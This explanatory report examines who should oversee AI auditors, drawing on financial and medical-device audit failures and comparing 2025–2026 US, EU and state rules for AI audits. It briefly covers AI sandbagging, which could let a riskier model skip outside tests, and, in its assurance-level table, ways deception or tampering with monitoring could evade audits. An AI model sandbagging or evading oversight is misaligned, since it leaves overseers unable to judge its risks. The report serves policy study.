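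Congress replaced the accounting profession's own reviews with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. The law requires public companies and brokers to pay for the board, so the auditors it inspects can't cut off its funding. Inspectors read the working papers behind selected audits. Every year they visit firms with more than 100 public clients, and they visit smaller firms at least every three years. The board can fine firms, ban individuals and revoke the registration that a firm needs to audit public companies.

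Several studies suggest that inspections improved audits. Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors of US-listed companies were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls if they could face inspection than if they were in countries that kept the inspectors out. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once inspections had begun, as one would expect if investors trusted the figures more. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that the more than 600 small auditors who left the market after the 2002 reform were generally worse than those who stayed.

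These measures are indirect, since nobody knows how many bad audits went undetected. The inspection results are less encouraging. In 2023 inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed, and in 39% in 2024. Inspectors often pick risky audits, so the average audit is probably better, but these rates are high for a system that was then over 20 years old.

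Auditors can also game the inspections. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, which gave it time to improve the files. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and other misconduct. An overseer of AI auditors would need to keep its inspection list secret, as evaluators do with held-out test sets.

### The certified breast implants

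The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants in Europe with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing group. TÜV Rheinland was a "notified body", a private organisation that a national government approves to check products under EU law. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone listed in its paperwork. TÜV Rheinland gave notice of its visits, so staff could hide the evidence. It reviewed documents and procedures but did not test the implants. The French regulator inspected PIP in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, and took the implants off the market. About 300,000 women worldwide had received them.

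TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it as well, and the rules had not clearly required it to do more. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or make unannounced visits, though they had to act on signs of a problem. French courts disagreed for years about TÜV Rheinland's liability, until the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent in 2021.

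A 2017 EU regulation tightened oversight of both manufacturers and the notified bodies that audit them. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples. National authorities assess the notified bodies jointly with experts from the European Commission and other countries. But the stricter system had less capacity, and in 2023 the EU postponed the regulation's deadlines, partly because notified bodies couldn't process all the applications in time.

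An AI audit that relies on a developer's documents has the same weakness as TÜV Rheinland's visits. If the auditor doesn't test the model that customers use, it may certify a model that exists only in those documents.

More recent accusations concern Delve, a startup that automates the paperwork for security certificates. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused the company of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. The original post, deepdelver's *Delve* (2026), also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions. Delve denies the claims and says that it supplies standard templates, while independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. An anonymous accusation and a denial don't establish that any certificate was false, so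 the case is much weaker evidence than Enron or PIP.

### What ends the chain

If an auditor needs a checker, then so does the checker, and the argument can go on forever. But extra layers soon stop being useful. Suppose auditors miss 20% of serious faults. An overseer repeats a random 10% of audits and finds 80% of the faults that the auditors missed in them. The share of faults that nobody finds is then:

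0.20 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.184, or 18.4%

The overseer reduces the share by only 1.6 percentage points. A second overseer that repeated 10% of the first one's work, with the same success rate, would reduce it by another 0.03 points. Overseers are therefore useful mainly because auditors work more carefully when someone may repeat their work. There is little reason to add a further layer that wouldn't change anyone's behaviour. More layers also wouldn't help with a fault in the standard, because every checker would apply the same standard.

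Legal liability is one possible way to hold the last checker to account. People who have suffered harm have their own reasons to investigate, so a lawsuit doesn't depend on another official checker. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the PIP case took more than a decade. AI auditors may also be too small to pay for the damage a model could do. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if their liability is out of proportion to their fees. It recommends limited legal protection for good-faith work, as long as this doesn't create cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

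Governments can act earlier. They can demand records, impose fines and close a firm, and they answer to courts and voters. They can also abandon an overseer. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate.

Repeated tests end the regress most directly when the right answer is known. If a laboratory reports the wrong amount of lead in a prepared sample, nobody needs a higher authority to see the mistake. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding test cases among routine work so that evaluators can't make a special effort on them. This would be harder for a full audit of a developer, because a whole company is difficult to fake, but it could work for smaller tasks, such as finding a planted flaw in a model or spotting an altered transcript.

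Public records let people outside the chain of oversight look for problems. The investor Jim Chanos and the journalist Bethany McLean used public documents to question Enron's finances months before the company collapsed. Outsiders could question AI audits in the same way only if the audit reports contained enough detail, but much of the evidence is confidential.

A sensible system would probably test auditors' competence repeatedly and rely on the state to compel access and punish misconduct. An overseer that ran no tests of its own could end up only reviewing paperwork, much as the firms that reviewed Andersen did.

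### Four levels of assurance

Calls to oversee algorithm auditors predate the current generation of AI models. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance and health, and concluded that audits alone would not make AI companies accountable. Kalkar and colleagues cite the paper for its argument that auditors need other institutions around them. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed people working in the field and recommended formally evaluating auditors, possibly including accreditation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), such surveys found that auditors lacked shared standards, tools and protections.

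*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, has a more detailed plan for the most advanced developers. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks, with queries to the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
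| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with many internal documents, staff interviews and some access to internals | Careless practice and selective reporting | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access and extensive monitoring | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

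The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI that summer went deeper than AAL-1 in some respects, because the investigators interviewed staff and read internal transcripts. But it fell well short of AAL-2, which takes months and looks at a company's practices more broadly.

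Stating an audit's level would help readers interpret a clean report. "We found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability" is much less reassuring after three weeks of queries than after a year inside the company. But the levels mostly describe time and access, not skill. In some auditing games, access to a model's internals added little, so a good AAL-1 audit might catch a fault that a poor AAL-2 audit misses. An overseer would need to publish auditors' detection rates as well as the levels of their audits.

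The levels apply to the whole company, because an audit of one low-risk product can miss a riskier model that the developer uses internally. Kalkar and colleagues instead want each finding to cover a specific version of a system in a specific setting, not a developer or a family of models in general. Company-wide levels are more useful to a government worried about a secret training run, and the narrower findings to a school buying an AI tutor.

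### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It would accredit auditors and write auditing standards, subject to a government's final approval. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, and fine the first auditor or revoke its accreditation if the work was bad. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete for specialists. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, to make it harder for one government to control the nonprofit. Many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

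Some of the people behind the proposal would benefit from it. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI insurer AIUC, although they did not have to endorse every claim. Brundage's own institute, AVERI, doesn't seem likely to earn audit fees, but its funders include AIUC and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. A demand for more audits from people who sell them deserves some suspicion, though their plan would also expose them to inspections and fines.

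Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom also work for evaluation organisations, propose an overseer that would review a mixture of audits chosen at random, high-stakes audits and audits that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each audit, require corrections or find it "materially deficient". An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to pay for further analysis or tests. After serious or repeated failures, an auditor could not get new work while the overseer reconsidered its status.

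The proposed overseer would not carry out evaluations, so it would never have to judge its own work. Separate bodies would certify individual evaluators and settle disputes about access. Like the clearinghouse proposal, the plan would not let developers choose their auditors. It separates roles most clearly of the proposals, but it requires several institutions that don't exist, and each would need some of the same scarce experts.

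### Starting with rules and people

Evaluators can adopt a standard before anyone is ready to accredit them. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information. To avoid conflicts of interest, for example, people should not evaluate a company if they or their close relatives directly own shares in it.

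SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safety filters, and reports which versions it received and whether the developer paid. The developer can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any removal affects its conclusions. Readers can compare these commitments with SecureBio's reports. But SecureBio is describing its own compliance, and AEF-1 doesn't provide an independent check on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that independent watchdogs could check compliance until a formal overseer exists.

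The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Firms that specialise in third-party assurance are a fairly small part of that market. The UK government planned to start with the people who do the work, by bringing together experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework as groundwork for a profession.

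Professional certification is easier to start than accreditation because an exam can cover fairly settled subjects, such as statistics and the handling of confidential data, while an accreditation body has to judge a firm's methods, which are still changing. But certifying people does not change their firm's incentives. Andersen's audit of Enron failed even though its staff included qualified accountants. Registration is quicker than certification or accreditation but proves less.

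### Objections to accrediting AI auditors now

An accreditation body needs a settled standard to assess against. Brundage and colleagues admit that no accepted set of criteria for frontier AI audits is detailed enough. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, from a network of nine countries and the EU, covers automated tests but leaves out red-teaming and AI agents. AI systems also change quickly, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically after an important change, but they acknowledge that there is no agreement on which changes count.

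This is a good reason to keep accreditation narrow, but a weaker reason to delay it. An overseer could already check whether an auditor keeps proper records, protects secrets, discloses its conflicts of interest and reports every test it ran. It could accredit a firm for hacking tests and refuse to accredit anyone for detecting deception until a method had succeeded in finding planted flaws. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want to limit each approval to a category of work and add requirements as the science improves. Customers might see the word "accredited" and ignore the scope, so the public certificate would have to state what the accreditation does not cover.

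Accreditation could also protect established firms from competition. If it cost $150,000 a year, a firm that did 30 audits a year would pay $5,000 per audit, while a firm that did two would pay $75,000, or a quarter of the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit. The 600 auditors who left after the 2002 reform were worse on average, so their departure may have helped investors. In AI, though, losing even a few firms could leave too little choice. Kalkar and colleagues propose simpler requirements for small evaluators and grants for new ones. An overseer could also base its fees on revenue, or admit firms without a long record if they pass a proficiency test.

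Accreditation could exclude critical outsiders, which would be harder to fix. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about risk. If these people write the accreditation requirements, they may unintentionally reject critics. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* adds that people from poorer countries are already underrepresented among evaluators. A developer could also dismiss an embarrassing result because its author was not accredited.

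Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take part in audits, but only in limited roles such as technical analysis. They also want researchers to have legal protection only if they follow best practice, which the overseer they propose might define. An outsider who disagreed with those rules and tested a model in another way could then lose protection.

The risk is smaller if accreditation controls only who may sign an official audit, and anyone may still test a public model and publish the results. The overseer could also be required to investigate credible complaints from people it hasn't accredited. Chanos and McLean had no official role in checking Enron's accounts, and surgeons noticed the ruptured implants while PIP still had its certificate.

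## What laws and pledges require of AI auditors

Governments began asking companies to hire AI auditors before there was a system for accrediting them. Their rules differ in how they define an auditor and in what happens to a company that doesn't hire one. The table compares five sets of rules, including a bill that Congress has not passed and a New York City law on hiring software, which has been in force the longest.

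| Question | White House accord | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act (bill) | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York City's hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit? | The six companies that signed | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", with two exceptions | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Nobody | Employers that use certain hiring software |
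| Who counts as an auditor? | No definition | Evaluators with expertise in the risk, testing experience and good security | A competent third party, plus a licensed firm for the largest developers | Firms on a state registry, with IVO status for proven experts | Anyone capable of impartial judgement |
| What does independence mean? | No definition | External to the developer and independent of it | No financial interest in each other, and no fee that depends on the result | IVOs must be independent of the companies they assess | No role in making or using the software, and no job with or stake in the employer or vendor |
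| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The developer | The developer | The client | The employer or vendor |
| What becomes public? | No requirement | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | A summary and a redacted report | A registry of auditors | A summary of the results |
| What is the penalty? | None | Fines under the EU's AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Unregistered firms may not conduct covered audits | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
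| When does it start? | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | A year after enactment, and later for licensed firms | IVO scheme in January 2027, registry by January 2029 | July 2023 |

All five let the company under audit or its supplier choose the auditor. None assigns auditors at random, the method Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat, so the incentive to hire a lenient auditor remains.

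### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord is only two pages long and, unlike the White House's framework for early access to models, it is public. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers of "controls and audits":

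1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees these teams and the auditor, receives their reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

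*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

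As Stan notes, auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may have to leave open which standards the auditor will check the controls against.

The main criticism of the accord is that almost any outside firm could count as the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to a narrow scope and then report favourably on those controls. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter definitions. But anyone can check the complaint against the two pages.

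A signatory would keep its promise either by giving an evaluator full access for a year or by paying a consultancy to spend two weeks on a single control. The companies could narrow this gap by following AEF-1 on conflicts of interest and stating the AI Assurance Level of each audit, but they don't have to.

The board committee could help if its members are willing to challenge management. The accord has the committee oversee the AI auditor but does not make it responsible for choosing one, so managers could still pick who reviews their work. American law goes further for financial audits by making a public company's independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing its auditor.

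In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. One advantage of a pledge is speed. The companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, whereas California's registry may not open until 2029. The disadvantage is that a company that misses the deadline faces little more than embarrassment.

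### Three approaches by the states

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits. California's two laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire them. Virginia's HB 797 calls for a study of licensing, so for now it doesn't require audits or create a recognised class of auditors.

Each approach has a weakness that another state's law could partly fix. Requiring audits can produce poor ones if there aren't enough competent auditors or nobody can tell who they are, while a list of competent auditors does little if developers have no reason to hire from it. California could later require audits by IVOs, or another state could accept California's designations, but until then the demand would have to come from customers.

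SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the final law puts California's Government Operations Agency in charge of the scheme, and working groups will help identify safety standards. The California State Assembly's analysis of the June 2026 version described a new AI Standards and Safety Commission instead. An existing agency can probably start sooner than a new one, but it may have to hire people who understand the tests.

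Supporters want the state to identify qualified, independent assessors so that customers don't have to decide for themselves whom to trust. They include Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification and is listed in the state Senate's analysis as the source of the bill. The voluntary design makes the law easier for companies to accept and lets the state learn before it imposes a duty, but it also allows a developer with something to hide to decline to take part.

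AB 1405's registry could be useful because it will let the public report misconduct by a named auditor, even though registering proves little about an auditor's skill. Such reports are less useful if future clients never learn the outcome, as can happen under CREST's confidential complaints process.

### When an EU developer can skip the outside evaluator

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the duties are binding, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

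The safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, meaning risks that could harm the public on a large scale. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signatories promise to test these models for each systemic risk themselves and to have qualified independent external evaluators test them too. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable security, and they must agree to protect confidential business information they receive.

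A developer does not need outside evaluators in two cases. In the first, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the full process or was on the market before the code came out. Among other conditions, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would make the new model riskier.

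This exception saves effort on minor updates, but it relies on benchmark scores. If sandbagging or a faulty test like OSWorld made a more dangerous model look no more capable than its predecessor, the developer could skip the outside tests that might have exposed the mistake.

The second exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Without this exception, a shortage of evaluators could keep a model off the market through no fault of its developer. But evaluators may turn down a job because the developer offers too little time or too limited access. A regulator would need to see the terms offered, as well as evidence that no qualified evaluator accepted them.

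Signatories of the code also promise not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. This is meant to keep private test questions from leaking. Unlike an evaluator, a regulator may be able to demand the records that would show whether a developer kept this promise.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. This gives the code far more force than the White House accord, although the fine is for breaking the AI Act rather than for failing to hire a particular evaluator.

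### The federal bill by Obernolte and Trahan

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from it on 23 July, with Trahan among five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the most detailed auditor rules of the five measures covered here. It would apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold.

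The bill would require every "large" developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to hire a third party each year to audit whether it had followed that framework. "Very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the safeguards were adequate.

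Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will test each new model's hacking ability for a week before release. The annual auditor would check whether they did, while the IVO would ask whether a week was long enough and whether the test could detect a dangerous model. If the annual audit were the only check, the developer could pass by following a weak plan that met the government's minimum requirements.

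The IVO's question is also much harder to answer. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. An IVO would therefore have to weigh, say, medical research against a small chance of a biological attack, and two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

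To get a licence, a firm would have to submit its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. But an IVO's main customers would be the largest AI developers. If it assessed six of them for equal fees and did no other work, each would supply about 17% of its income. The Under Secretary would have to decide in regulations how much dependence to allow.

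Several provisions would make it riskier for an IVO to hide bad news:

- The IVO sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.
- The report must describe any important limits on scope or access.
- The government can order a further assessment to reproduce the findings, much as inspectors repeated readings in Gujarat.
- The IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

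The last rule gives an IVO a strong reason to report every weakness it suspects. That should reduce missed faults but could increase false alarms, because the bill has no similar rule for warnings that turn out to be wrong.

The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Even then, an IVO would be immune if it had followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's rules. This immunity should make firms more willing to become IVOs, but it leaves the threat of losing their licence as the main way to hold them to account.

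Developers that broke the audit rules could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. The power to restrict a model may matter more than these penalties. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity got its licence. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and that licence came on 1 January 2028, those developers would have until 1 January 2029. If no suitable firm qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin. The bill therefore avoids forcing developers to hire unqualified auditors, but it relies on a market that doesn't yet exist. Congress's own auditors would have to report on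 that market every year.

Obernolte says the bill focuses on the largest developers and gives them clear rules. Its sponsors want national standards to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Fathom (2026) calls it the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, considers it a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill's ban on shared financial interests only partly addresses that objection, since developers would still choose and pay both the annual auditor and the IVO.

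The bill has not become law. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### New York City's experience with a vague audit duty

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 provides the best available evidence of what happens when a government requires AI audits but specifies little about the auditors. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

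The test itself is simple. For each sex and for each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool. Other laws still ban discrimination.

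The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who helped to make, sell or use the tool, or who has a job with or a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But they require no qualification, exam or licence.

Before enforcement began, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Workday, argued that independent audits were not feasible. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the group called the auditing landscape "nascent" and said the field lacked standards and professional oversight bodies. Some of the group's members sell hiring software and would bear part of the cost, but the description was accurate. The same objection applies to any duty to audit frontier models that begins before there is a way to tell which auditors are competent.

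Few employers published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do so. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply or is ignoring it. An employer may also avoid publishing an unflattering ratio because it could help someone sue for discrimination.

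Enforcement relied on complaints from people who often had no way of knowing that a tool had assessed them. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

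The loose definition of an auditor also caused trouble. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found wide disagreement about who was a legitimate auditor, as well as difficulty getting data. This partly supports the Business Software Alliance's objection, but accredited auditors would not have fixed the two largest problems: employers could decide they were exempt, and the city seldom checked.

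It is clear whom the White House accord covers, because the six companies have said publicly that it applies to them. Its enforcement is even weaker, though, because no agency can punish a company for a poor audit. The FRONTIER Act would use revenue and spending to decide who is covered, which leaves less room for argument than New York's test. It would also send reports to officials who could act on them.

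### Whether test methods have to be public

None of the five sets of rules requires an AI developer or its auditor to publish a safety test in full. New York City's rules come closest to an open method because they include the formula for the impact ratio. Outsiders can check the arithmetic but don't get the underlying data about candidates.

The FRONTIER Act would require audit reports to describe the methods used, and developers would have to publish those reports within 30 days. They could first remove trade secrets, details of their safeguards and information that might threaten security. An IVO's private benchmark might well count as a trade secret. Developers would have to describe the nature of each removal in the public version and explain why they made it. If a removal from an IVO's report seemed too broad, federal or state law officers could ask the Under Secretary to review it.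 An IVO would also give the government its detailed methods in its licence application, but these would not have to be published.

Under the EU code, developers give the Commission's AI Office a description of their evaluations, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets at most a summary. Five examples could reveal an obviously broken grader, but a fault that affects 5% of answers would show up in them only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).
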